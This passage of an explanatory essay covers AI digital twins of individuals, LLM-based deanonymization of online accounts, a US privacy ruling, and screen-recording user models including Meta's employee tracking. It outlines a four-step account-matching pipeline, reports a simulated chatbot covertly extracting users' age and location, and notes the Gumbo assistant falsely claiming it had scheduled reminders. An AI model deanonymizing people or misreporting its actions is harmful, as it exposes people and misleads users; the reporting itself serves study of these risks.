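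Kinzinger and Hartmann think their twins did better than Peng's because each question in the German panel reveals more about the individual. The choice of test questions probably also matters. They drew their test questions at random from the same survey that supplied the records, so most had closely related questions in the prompt, even after they removed near-duplicates. Someone's job, working hours and home are strong clues to their income, whereas a personality test is a much weaker clue to whether they would share a particular news article. Existing records are good for predicting responses similar to those they contain but poor for predicting unfamiliar reactions, so the two studies are compatible.

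### Two hours of interview

An interview can cover more ground than a questionnaire because people bring up what matters to them. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and their views on society, and made up follow-up questions. A language model then read each transcript and answered other questions as that person. The interviews date from 2024, but the revised paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model.

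On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, Park and colleagues measured how often a twin picked exactly the same answer as the person. Twins given only demographics were right 60.4% of the time, barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. With the interview, accuracy rose to 69.4%. A set of survey answers did equally well, and the two together reached 72.8%. Two weeks later, participants gave the same answers as before 79.5% of the time.

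Here too, most of the benefit came from a small part of the record. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only to 67.1%, so a fifth of the transcript kept about three quarters of the improvement over demographics. Adding survey answers to a complete interview helped more than restoring the missing four fifths. Interviews were better for predicting answers about work, religion and class, and surveys were better for predicting attitudes. An AI with a lot of one kind of record may therefore gain more from a little of another kind than from more of the same.

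The twins were poor at predicting choices in economic games. Participants played five games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger, and could earn real money. Guessing the average choice of all participants would have been at least as accurate as any prompted twin. Twins given survey answers predicted the differences between people's choices somewhat less well than twins given only demographics. The model tended to play closer to the choice that earns the most, whatever the person had said about themselves.

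Peng and colleagues criticized the earlier version of Park and colleagues' study because outsiders could not obtain the data or check how far the interviews overlapped with the test questions. They also objected that it calculated correlations across questions for each person, which lets a twin score well just by matching which answers are generally high or low. Park and colleagues have since screened 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions and dropped 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions. By their own estimate, participants still gave the answer to about one test question in ten during the interviews, and said enough to infer the answers to about four in ten. This overlap would be a flaw in a test of psychological insight, but an AI that searched a person's records would find such answers too. Five of the study's researchers have a stake in companies that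 simulate people, although they designed the study before those companies existed.

### A model of people in general

Some researchers train a model on human behavior in general before modeling individuals. The best-known example is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues made in 2025 by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, the fine-tuning improved its predictions of participants it had not trained on, and the improvement carried over to new tasks.

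When Peng's team gave Centaur the *Twin-2K-500* records, it did worse than the general-purpose GPT-4.1, although it should be a good starting point for a twin. They suspect that the older Llama model it is built on, or the way they formatted the questions, may be the cause. In 2026 Binz and colleagues reported that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes it less like people. They also found that telling a chatbot to play a particular person did not improve its predictions of individuals in their experiments.

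Critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought and would fit almost any data with regular patterns, whether or not the data came from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could give the same answers, so matching people's answers can't show that Centaur works as they do. Neither criticism makes Centaur's predictions worse. They matter more when an AI is meant to learn what people value, since Armstrong and Mindermann showed that even perfect predictions of what people do aren't enough to determine their values.

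### Noise, weak models or missing data

A digital twin's errors might come from missing information, which more surveillance could supply. If they come instead from people's inconsistency or from the model's failure to use the data it already has, more surveillance would not help.

People's inconsistency explains part of the twins' error. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) found that, in the *Twin-2K-500* data, twins tended to miss the questions people answered inconsistently, with a correlation of 0.62. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) found nearly the same pattern and suggests that ambiguous questions cause trouble for both people and twins. If a person reads a question one way in January and another way in February, watching them in between will not reveal which answer they will give.

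But noise alone cannot explain a correlation as low as 0.20. If every answer combines a stable tendency with random noise, and people's answers on two occasions correlate at *r*, then a twin that knew everyone's stable tendency exactly would correlate with one round of answers at √*r*. In Park's study, people's answers to survey questions with ordered options correlated at 0.76 over two weeks, so a perfect twin could reach about 0.87. For noise alone to limit a perfect twin to 0.20, *r* would have to be 0.04, meaning people answered almost at random. Choices in the economic games were even more consistent, correlating at 0.90 over two weeks, so people had stable habits that the twins failed to predict.

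Part of the remaining gap comes from the models. Park and colleagues tested an open model, Qwen3.5, which answered 69.0% of the survey questions correctly when given a person's interview and survey answers. After they fine-tuned it on other participants' answers to the same questions, it reached 75.2% without any new information about the person, 4.3 points below people's own test-retest consistency of 79.5%. Better general-purpose models also seem to help. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite an earlier version of Park's study, in which GPT-4o reached 86% of the test-retest level. With interviews and surveys together, Opus 5.5 scores 72.8%, or about 92% of that level, though the two versions may not have scored exactly the same questions.

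No amount of data about a person would fix some of the models' mistakes. When Toubia and colleagues asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins gave the correct number, 54, because they drew on the model's own knowledge. About 45% of people refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk, while only 4% of their twins refused it. Di Cursi and colleagues, whose models learned little from Facebook posts, also gave the models each person's true personality scores. GPT-4 turned these into fairly faithful questionnaire answers for extraversion and neuroticism, but the three smaller models often reverted towards average answers despite having the scores.

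Twins can also rely too heavily on a few facts. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis by Florès of twins given up to 500 of a person's answers. A few profile variables predicted the twins' responses better than they predicted the real people's. Given a year of sensor data, such a model might just apply a few more stereotypes to the person.

The best evidence that the records lack the needed information is Peng and colleagues' comparison with an ordinary statistical method, which does not have a language model's tendencies. They trained it separately for each outcome on the full records and real answers of up to 650 people, then had it predict the outcome for everyone else. The correlation between its predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29, so the records seem to contain little about how people would respond to those new questions. This isn't proof, because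 650 people is a small sample for learning which of 500 answers matter, and a better method might find more. But newer language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve on GPT-4.1 either.

How much new data would help depends on what the AI is predicting. For attitudes and ordinary facts about someone's life, a well-trained model with a few hours of the person's own words already predicts their answers almost as consistently as they repeat them, and most of the remaining improvement is likely to come from better training. More surveillance would take a lot of effort to gain a few points of accuracy. For choices with real stakes and reactions to unfamiliar things, people are often consistent, but their existing records are little help in predicting what they will do, so new data could help a great deal.

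That new data could come from questions rather than surveillance. Park and colleagues propose recording what people do on their computers, with their consent, but also asking a few questions about how they would divide money between themselves and others. An AI that weighs the value of information against the burden of collecting it should try the questions first. Nobody has yet shown that a wristband or a room sensor would predict how people play the games better than five more minutes of questions would.

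### What twins mean for the people they copy

Building a twin injures nobody, and the participants in these studies agreed to take part. Toubia and colleagues paid up to $37 for all four rounds, and about 450 of the 2,509 people who completed the first round did not finish, so leaving was evidently easy. Taking the data back would be much harder, because the *Twin-2K-500* records are public and have been downloaded about 15,000 times. They identify people by code numbers and include questionnaires on anxiety and depression. Park's team kept its interviews private, and participants consented only to their use in academic research.

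Customers may have less say. Kinzinger and Hartmann argue that a company with roughly 1,000 answers per customer, from surveys and loyalty programs, already has enough to build useful twins. Those customers may have answered to get a discount or complain about a delivery. The company can ask a twin about other topics, including ones the customer would have declined to discuss, without the customer knowing.

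The twins' answers can also misrepresent people in ways that suit whoever is asking. Peng and colleagues found that twins were most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The twins also accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than the participants did, and considered targeted online advertising less of an intrusion on privacy. A company that asked its customers' twins whether they minded being tracked would hear fewer objections than if it asked the customers.

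## Linking scattered records to one person

Adding a few records of a new kind sometimes improves a digital twin more than adding more of the same kind. For most people, records of other kinds already exist, scattered across websites, companies and government offices, often under different names. Joining them, called data aggregation, requires no interviews or new sensors, so it is the easiest way for reading the records someone leaves behind to turn into surveillance.

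### How a few facts single someone out

Suppose someone posts anonymously on a forum for a city of a million people. Over a year, she mentions five ordinary things about herself. The shares in this table are invented.

| What the posts reveal | Share of people it fits | People left |
|---|---|---|
| She is a woman | 1 in 2 | 500,000 |
| She is 34 | 1 in 70 | 7,143 |
| She lives in a certain district | 1 in 40 | 179 |
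| She is a nurse | 1 in 50 | 3.6 |
| She keeps a greyhound | 1 in 200 | 0.02 |

The last row means that almost certainly no one else in the city matches all of these facts. The calculation treats the facts as unrelated, but they are somewhat related. If nine in ten nurses are women, about six people remain after the fourth fact instead of four, but the greyhound is still enough to identify her.

Identifying one person in a much larger crowd doesn't take many more facts. Twenty facts that each halve the remaining group are enough to pick one person out of a million, and 33 are enough to pick one out of everyone on Earth. In real data, too, a few facts are often enough. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, cite earlier findings that postal code, birth date and sex single out 87% of Americans, and that knowing where someone was at four different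 times singles out 95% of people in a set of phone records.

Re-identification, or finding out which person an anonymous record belongs to, takes a description that fits only one person and a second record that contains both the name and some of the same facts. Narayanan and Shmatikov showed this years ago by matching anonymous Netflix ratings to public reviews on the film site IMDb. Their method needed tables of ratings, but most of what people write online is not in a table. Until recently, linking such writing to one person took a skilled investigator many hours, so few people were worth investigating this way.

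### Inferring what people did not state

People rarely write down their age or district, but language models can often work them out. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 correctly guessed that the commuter was in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual maneuver.

The researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users and labeled eight facts about the writers, such as their age, sex and income. While labeling, they could search the web and see which forum each comment came from, but the nine language models they tested saw only the comments. GPT-4 did best, matching 85.5% of the labels overall. It matched 86% for location, 78% for age and 62.5% for income, though there were only 40 income labels.

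Nobody checked the answers with the Reddit users, so these figures measure the models' agreement with careful human readers, and the same clue could have misled both the models and the readers. But the figures show that a program can replace the readers. The readers spent about 112 hours labeling, and Staab and colleagues estimate that the models cost a hundredth as much and took less than a hundredth of the time.

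GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right after a commercial tool had removed places, names, ages, dates and organizations from the comments. The tool worked best when people had stated a fact outright. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the easiest labels, but only from 69% to 62% on the hardest, where the clue might be local slang.

A chatbot can also draw such clues out of people. In a simulation, GPT-4 posed as a friendly companion while secretly trying to learn each user's age, sex and place of residence. It guessed 59% of these correctly, although the simulated users had instructions not to reveal them.

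A wrong inference can lead a search to the wrong person, so some systems try to limit guessing. *GraphProfiler* (2026) instructs the model to answer "Unknown" when the texts do not support an inference, to avoid stereotypes, and to rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

### Matching accounts by the thousand

Lermen and colleagues used language models to match whole accounts in four steps:

1. Extract: a model reads a user's posts and summarizes clues such as jobs, places, hobbies and details that slipped out.
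2. Search: another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that a program can quickly find the most similar ones, such as the closest 100 out of 89,000.
3. Reason: a language model compares the shortlist with the target and picks the best match, or none. A stronger model may then check the choice.
4. Calibrate: the program gives each match a confidence score and keeps only those above a threshold.

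Precision is the share of the program's matches that are correct, and recall is the share of findable people that it correctly finds. A higher threshold gives fewer matches but higher precision.

To avoid unmasking people who were hiding, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, then had the program look for each person among about 89,000 users. With the threshold set for 99% precision, it found 45.1% of them. Without the reasoning step it found 4.4%, and a version of the Netflix method found 0.1%.

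At 90% precision, recall fell only modestly as the number of candidates grew, from 68% among 1,000 to 55% among 89,000. If the trend continued, recall would be about 45% among a million candidates, though no one has tested the program on that many.

The amount a person posts matters much more. In another test, the researchers split each of 9,781 Reddit users' film comments in two, with those from the main film forum in one half and those from smaller forums in the other. They tried to match the halves using only what each user had said about films. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users whose halves had one film in common, and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

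An AI agent with a search engine can do much of this linking without a special program. Given summaries of 338 Hacker News users, an agent named 226 correctly and gave the wrong name for 25. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. The researchers also tried the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. It seems to have identified nine of the 33 scientists who had described their past research, but the researchers had to judge these matches themselves.

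The Hacker News users in these tests had all linked to their real names, so they were probably less careful than someone with a reason to hide. The Reddit users had not, but two halves of one account are likely to be more alike than two accounts that a person keeps separate. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high for these reasons. They argue that false matches should be no more common among ordinary users, but that depends on how many targets are in the crowd at all. Let π be the share who are, *r* the recall, *m* the rate of wrong matches for people who are in the crowd, and *f* the rate of matches for people who are not. Then

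precision = π*r* ÷ (π*r* + π*m* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose *r* is 0.45 and both error rates are 0.005. If every target is in the crowd, 99% of the matches are right. If only one target in a hundred is in the crowd, that falls to 47%.

An investigator could raise the threshold to avoid this. The researchers estimate that their method could find 9% of the findable Reddit users at 90% precision, even when only one target in 10,000 has a match. That precision would require no more than about one false match per million targets who are not in the crowd, but they tested only 5,000 such targets. A single false match among them would have cut the estimated precision to about 4%. The method clearly works when an investigator has good reason to think the person is in the crowd, but 5,000 targets are too few to show that it can be trusted in a search for someone who probably isn't.

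### Inferring values from a month of chat

People often tell chatbots things they would not post online. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that everyday conversations with language models routinely contain sensitive material, and that what a model can infer may build up across conversations.

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested whether a model could infer what people care about. Twenty people in their twenties chatted with a bot called Day, usually over several weeks. Day's instructions were to talk like a curious friend and did not mention values. Afterwards, a language model read each person's chats and predicted how that person would answer a 57-question survey of values, on a scale from 1 to 6. The participants also took the survey themselves.

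The model matched people's own scores exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Random answers would match 17% of the time and come within one point at most half the time, so the chats revealed something, but not much. Shown two unlabeled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 participants preferred the one based on their own answers. The other five preferred the model's, some because they had misread survey questions or habitually chosen the middle of the scale.

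Some of the model's mistakes came from treating topics a person hadn't mentioned as unimportant to them. One participant rated the security of his country 5, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never brought it up. When he read the model's explanation, he began to agree with it. Yun and colleagues see this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. A person's agreement is also weak evidence that a model represents them accurately, because a fluent explanation can change their mind.

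Participants were impressed and uneasy. One felt "exposed", and another said Day had seemed like a person but had been taking notes in the background. Thirteen ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values, and 17 worried about companies using the technology to profile people's values. The researchers share that worry and warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding of people to mislead them.

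### When many observations become a search

American courts have spent years considering whether a series of lawful observations can together require a judge's permission. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable government searches, and police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. They do not need one to watch a car on a public road, but under the mosaic theory, enough such observations can together count as a search. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* explains that the theory is named for the way many tiles form a picture, though a single tile shows little.

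In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a car with a GPS device. Anyone could have seen the car go by, but five of the nine justices agreed that such tracking was a search because police could not previously have recorded a car's every movement. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended this reasoning to seven days of phone-location records that police had obtained from a wireless carrier. With such records, police could look up the past movements of almost anyone, including people nobody had suspected at the time.

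The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) went further, in a case that began with a 2019 robbery at a Virginia credit union. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant ordering Google to provide data on phones that had been within 150 meters of the credit union. The search then narrowed much as it did in the example of the nurse. According to Jacobs's *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant*, Google first provided data on 19 users without their names. The police asked for more detail on some of them, and Google eventually named three, including Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

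The government argued that two hours of location data reveal little. The Supreme Court answered that even a single trip to a psychiatrist or a defense lawyer can be private, and that limiting police to a short window gives people little protection if police can choose that window from a complete record. The government also argued that Chatrie had voluntarily given the data to Google. Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, took a similar view because Chatrie had chosen to turn the tracking on. The majority replied that Google repeatedly pressed users to do so without telling them in the prompt how often it would record their location, and that nearly everything people do on a phone involves giving data to some company. The justices held, six to three, that obtaining the data was a search, and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

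Stevens & Lee think the ruling may end the mosaic theory in practice. If two hours of location data already count as a search, courts no longer have to decide how much data must be combined to make one. That strengthens protection for location data but leaves protection for other kinds uncertain. Justice Alito asked in dissent why a person's search history or payment records should be treated differently, since they can be just as revealing. The law professor Solove (2026), in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, answers "maybe" to whether the government can still buy personal data from brokers.

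The Chatrie ruling probably does little to protect people who post under a false name. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read it as protecting highly sensitive data that the user did not share for the company's benefit. People post on a public forum so that others will read what they write. The Fourth Amendment also restricts only the government, so a company can match accounts without a warrant.

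### Joining the government's own records

Governments can also combine records they already hold. In March 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data, with the stated aim of reducing fraud and waste. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported on ELITE, an app that the data and AI company Palantir had made for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that arrests people for deportation. The app shows possible targets on a map, opens a file on each one and scores how likely the person's address is to be current. Some of the addresses come from the health department that oversees Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes.

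The address score serves a similar purpose to the confidence threshold in account matching, but a mistake can send armed officers to the wrong home. Patients gave their addresses to get medical care, so using the addresses for arrests breaks the norms of that setting. Patients who refused to share an address would have gone without the insurance. *Chatrie* does not obviously help them, because it concerned police taking records from a company, and here the government already had the records.

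### The reply that nothing new was collected

Defenders of aggregation can argue that it collects no new information. The Hacker News posts and LinkedIn profiles were already public, and a patient detective could have connected them. Lermen and colleagues agree that their models use the same clues a skilled investigator would notice.

Linking two records can reveal something that neither contains. A forum post may show that someone at a firm thinks their boss is a fool, and LinkedIn may list everyone who works there, but neither shows which employee wrote the post. If a program matches the post to a profile, the boss can find out who wrote it, and the employee can lose their job.

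The lower cost also changes who is at risk. When matching took hours of skilled work, investigators saved it for important targets. Attempting to identify 100,000 accounts at $1 to $4 each would cost $100,000 to $400,000, which many companies and police forces could afford. Jacobs quotes the computer scientist Jason Hong making the same point about location data, that police may be tempted to use surveillance all the time if it becomes far cheaper.

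Choosing to post does not mean that people accepted this risk. The Reddit comments in Staab's study date from 2012 to early 2016, when no program could have read them this way. Even today, someone writing a tenth film review cannot tell whether that review will make them identifiable. The argument that people accepted the risk by posting is more convincing for those who have posted very little, since the program seldom found them.

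None of these experiments tested whether joining people's records helps an AI predict them better. Better prediction seems likely when the records cover different parts of a person's life, but the benefit could be small if the model makes poor use of the data it already has, as some digital twins do. Joining the records removes people's anonymity even if predictions don't improve.

People have few ways to stop their records from being linked. Deleting an account does not remove the copies others have made. Companies can do more by not holding the data. Since July 2025 Google has kept its location records on users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in *Chatrie*. A public forum cannot hide its posts from readers, but it can limit bulk downloads. AI companies could try to block requests to identify people, but Lermen and colleagues doubt this would work, because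 summarizing a profile, searching for similar ones and ranking the results all look like ordinary tasks.

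## Recording what people do on their computers

Linking uses records that people have already left, while recording someone's screen creates new ones. These can include things the person never sent or published, such as a message they deleted without sending or an hour they spent stuck on one paragraph. Two recent projects collected nearly the same data this way. Researchers built an assistant that describes its user for the user's own benefit, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, recorded its employees to train AI.

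### Turning screenshots into statements about a person

A general user model is a list of plain-English statements about a person that software writes based on their computer use. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) built software that takes a screenshot whenever the user types or clicks. One AI model turns the screenshots into a written log, and a second infers the statements from the log.

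In the propose step, the model lists what it can infer from the screen and gives each inference a confidence from 0 to 1. If a friend's wedding invitation appears, the inference that the friend has invited the user to a wedding gets 1.0, because the invitation is in plain view. The inference that the user needs to buy or rent a suit gets only 0.4, because it is a guess rather than something written on the screen.

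In the retrieve step, the program searches its earlier statements for related ones. For the wedding, it might find that the user owns no suitable clothes (0.6) and has to budget as a PhD student (0.5). Recent statements count for more. The program multiplies the relevance of a statement that is *t* days old by

e<sup>−2α*t*</sup>

where α is higher for facts that go out of date quickly. At α = 0.1, a statement keeps about 82% of its weight after a day and 25% after a week. At α = 1, it keeps only 14% after a day.

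In the revise step, the model rewrites old statements in light of new ones. In the researchers' example, the model had recorded that the user looked at ice cream recipes while writing, and later that the user sent recipes to a colleague during a meeting. Each statement had a confidence of 6 out of 10. The model merged them into the statement that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, and gave it 10 out of 10, which is high for a conclusion based on two observations. If the wedding guest later browsed suit rentals, the model could raise its guess of 0.4 in the same way.

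Before any of this, an audit step tries to keep out whatever the user would not want recorded. It applies contextual integrity, using what the user usually shares, and with whom, to judge whether new information belongs in the model of the user. If a professor who discusses money only with his spouse types a bank password, the audit should block it. But the audit is a language model reading the log, so it can block the password only after reading it.

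An assistant called Gumbo uses the list to offer help. After one of the researchers received a wedding invitation, it found a place to rent a suit within the researcher's budget. Gumbo first has to decide whether a suggestion is worth an interruption. It estimates the probability *P* that the user would value the suggestion, the benefit *B* if so, the cost *C* of a useless interruption, and the cost *M* of staying silent when it could have helped. It interrupts if

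*P* × *B* − (1 − *P*) × *C* > −*P* × *M*, or equivalently, *P* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C* + *M*)

If *B* is 6, *C* is 3 and *M* is 1, the threshold is 0.3, so Gumbo would suggest a suit rental if it estimated a more than 30% chance that the user had a use for one. An assistant whose interruptions bother people little therefore has a reason to act on guesses about them that are probably wrong.

### How well the statements fitted

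The researchers first tested the model on email. Eighteen people each gave it their last 200 messages and then judged ten of its statements about them. On average, they rated 76.15% of the statements as accurate. They rated every statement at the highest confidence level as accurate, but there were few of these because the 180 statements were spread across all levels.

A statement can be accurate without revealing much. For example, one participant accepted the statement that they are "aware of the risks associated with investing", which fits most adults. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Two simpler versions of the program, which could not search earlier statements, were about as accurate as the full version, so the researchers also asked participants which version's statements they preferred. Participants preferred the full version in 62% of its comparisons.

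The confidence scores matter because an assistant acts on them. The researchers evaluated them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the confidence and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one), so lower is better. The full version scored 0.17, only slightly better than the score of about 0.18 that a program would have got by giving every statement a confidence of 0.76. The researchers found that the model mostly erred by being underconfident about true statements, so its scores may separate true from false better than this comparison suggests.

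In the second test, five people let Gumbo record their screens for five days. It collected data silently for the first day and made suggestions for the other four. Participants rated 79% of the statements accurate, but the Brier score rose to 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every statement a confidence of 0.5. With only five people, the difference could be due to chance, but the result does not support the researchers' description of the model as well calibrated.

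We can't tell from the two accuracy figures how much screen recording adds to email, because the tests involved different people and different statements. Some of Gumbo's suggestions are better evidence, because they drew on habits that an inbox probably wouldn't show. One participant usually starts a bare outline when a new idea comes up, and Gumbo wrote such an outline for a framework the participant had been reading about. Another watched streams of video games, and Gumbo used where they paused and what they replayed to infer which characters they liked.

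Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. About another fifth were promising but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. For example, it told one person that it had scheduled reminders, which it had no way to do. Two of the five participants asked to keep the system after the study.

### Too candid for comfort

Some of the statements that participants marked as correct made them uncomfortable. The model wrote that one person was "unhappy with their job", that another was struggling to fix bugs in a research project, and that a third might be under stress from unread emails. The person struggling with bugs felt judged, and the one with unread emails felt "validated". Two others found such statements funny. A participant in the email test called one statement "not wrong per se" but strange to see in writing.

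Users of a general user model can edit or delete any statement in it. One participant wanted to hide the statements about their abilities and see only the suggestions. The researchers consider this option, but it would keep users from correcting the hidden statements.

Participants in the email test flagged seven of the 180 statements as privacy violations. One person objected to statements that named friends. Three of the flags came from someone whose model had treated the contents of a phishing email as the person's own interests. Anyone who can email a person may therefore be able to add false information to that person's model.

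The system also reads messages from people who never installed it. One participant was delighted with a plan for moving house that took account of their roommate, their shared budget and a conversation half in another language. To make that plan, Gumbo had to read the roommate's side of the conversation.

All five participants in the screen test knew the researchers or knew someone who did. One said they would never have installed the program without knowing and trusting the researcher. The researchers want the whole system to run on the user's own computer, but in the tests the models ran on servers they controlled. They warn that other organizations might build such models of people without their consent. A record that someone is unhappy with their job, for instance, would be more dangerous if their employer had it.

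### Why Meta recorded its employees

In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that it would install software on their work computers to record how they used them, a project it called the Model Capability Initiative. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) quotes an internal announcement in which Meta explained that AI models were good at research and coding but still lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts.

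AI agents that do office work need these skills, and existing records do not teach them well. The web holds many finished spreadsheets but few recordings of people making them. Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, complained in 2024 that nobody had a pool of good data for agents "just sitting around", according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Artificial examples are a poor substitute because, as the engineer Kayne McGladrey points out in TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes*, they lack people's unpredictable responses to surprises, such as a window that moves or changes size.

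Meta's software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and took occasional screenshots to show what the clicks were for. It did not run on phones. Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’* lists Gmail, Google Chat and the code editor VS Code among the apps it covered. The full list had more than 200 apps and websites, according to a Reuters report in Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026).

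Meta promised to use the data only to train AI, not to judge anyone's performance. Its spokesman Dave Arnold said the project focused on how people interact with computers, not on what their screens showed. The journalist Turner reports that employees heard at a staff meeting in May that the content was "sort of stripped out as much as is possible". Meta could also point out that staff agree to monitoring of their work devices when they join, as Biometric Update's *Meta tracks employee keystroke data for agentic AI model training* notes.

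Meta's recording of its own staff arguably exposed fewer outsiders' secrets than some alternatives. For example, *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) describes reports that OpenAI had asked contractors to upload real documents from their previous jobs and remove the confidential parts themselves.

### What employees objected to

In the top-rated comment under the announcement, an employee asked how to opt out. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that nobody could opt out on a work laptop. Employees also asked how Meta would avoid recording their health and financial details, since the software ran in Gmail. Bosworth suggested that anyone concerned could avoid checking personal email at work. That would keep some private information from being recorded, but employees also handle passwords and immigration documents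 on work computers, sometimes because their jobs require it.

One employee used an AI tool to analyze the software's log files and concluded that, besides clicks, the software recorded the web addresses people visited, changes to their code and anything they copied and pasted, and stored all this unencrypted. Other employees replicated the analysis. The employee thought so much data could produce an AI that can work out which menu option to choose and what to do next. Arnold called the post's conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but did not answer questions about its claims. The post later disappeared, and Arnold would not say whether Meta had removed it.

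Meta's leaders wanted AI to learn more than how to use menus. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* quotes leaked audio in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that models learn from watching "really smart people do things", and that Meta's staff were smarter on average than the contractors it could hire. Contractors can show an AI how a menu works, so his reason for recording staff instead makes sense mainly if the AI is meant to learn how skilled people do their jobs. Bosworth had described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

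Employees could therefore reasonably fear that they were training their replacements. In the week of the announcement, Meta also confirmed it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Platformer compares the project to Taylorism, the practice of timing factory workers' movements so that managers could standardize the work and give it to cheaper workers. It adds that Meta's contractors had long worked under close automated monitoring and in worse conditions.

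In the BBC's *Meta halts worker tracking for AI training due to privacy fears*, one employee says many technical staff were open to improving Meta's models but were angry that the company had forced the tracking on them with "no consent".

### From petition to suspension

By the end of May, more than 1,600 employees had signed a petition that opposed the project and warned that collecting the data created a risk of breaches. The total later passed 1,800. The software covered tens of thousands of people, so most did not sign. They may have accepted the recording or thought it unwise to put their names on a petition during layoffs.

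In early June Meta began letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, for example to make a personal appointment. They could also ask to be excluded permanently, though Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, doubted that Meta would grant every request. The protesters still wanted Meta to end the project "entirely, immediately, forever".

On June 22 a Meta engineer warned colleagues that anyone in the company could open the collected data. The 45,000 exposed database tables included private conversations and information about people's performance. One employee said the exposed data also included personal tax and medical records, according to Quartz (2026). Bosworth admitted that the project had not met the standards in its own privacy review. Meta paused the project within hours of the warning, whereas the petition had won only half-hour breaks from the recording.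 The company said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data.

The project was still on hold in mid-September 2026. Meta says it is suspended, not canceled, and would be optional if it returned. William Fitzgerald, who runs a firm that supports workers' campaigns, called the protest "a historic win", while Bosworth said in a leaked recording from July that it had made the company worse by making change harder.

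The public does not know whether Meta has trained a model on the data. According to a Business Insider report cited in NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*, a Meta manager said in July that the company had not used the data for its latest models. Bosworth told staff the same month that the data had been more useful than Meta expected. Both statements could be true if researchers used the recordings only in experiments or to train other models, but Meta has not explained. There is no public evidence that two months of recording taught an AI to use software better than data from paid volunteers could have.

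### Nearly the same data on different terms

| | General user model | Model Capability Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | The user, by design, though the researchers' servers processed it in the tests | Meta |
| Who can delete it | The user, one statement at a time | Meta, but not for one employee on request |
| Who gains from the model | The user, through suggestions | Meta, if its agents learn office work, and perhaps employees whom the agents relieve of dull tasks |
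| What refusal costs | The assistant's help, and $75 for people in the screen test | At launch, US staff could not refuse on a work laptop; from June they could take short pauses or ask for an exemption |

Meta told staff it could not delete one employee's data because it had separated the data from their identities and could no longer look anyone up. But language models can often match unnamed text to its author, so the separation did not reliably hide who employees were, even though it stopped them from having their data deleted.

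Like Gumbo, Meta's software collected messages from people who were not using it. European privacy rules kept Meta from installing it on computers in Europe, but it still captured emails and chats that employees there sent to American colleagues. Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group NOYB told Reuters that this conflicts with EU law because people wrote the messages to do their jobs, not to train AI. Meta told the Irish data protection regulator that neither EU employees' data nor screen content was part of the tool's "primary purpose". That may have been Meta's intent, but the software collected both.

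The two projects also differ in whom they model. A general user model describes one person, so its main danger is that someone else will read it or use it against that person. Meta wanted a model of how people in general do office work. An employee could lose a job to an agent built from the recordings even if nobody linked those recordings to that employee, so better anonymity would address complaints about privacy but not about being replaced.

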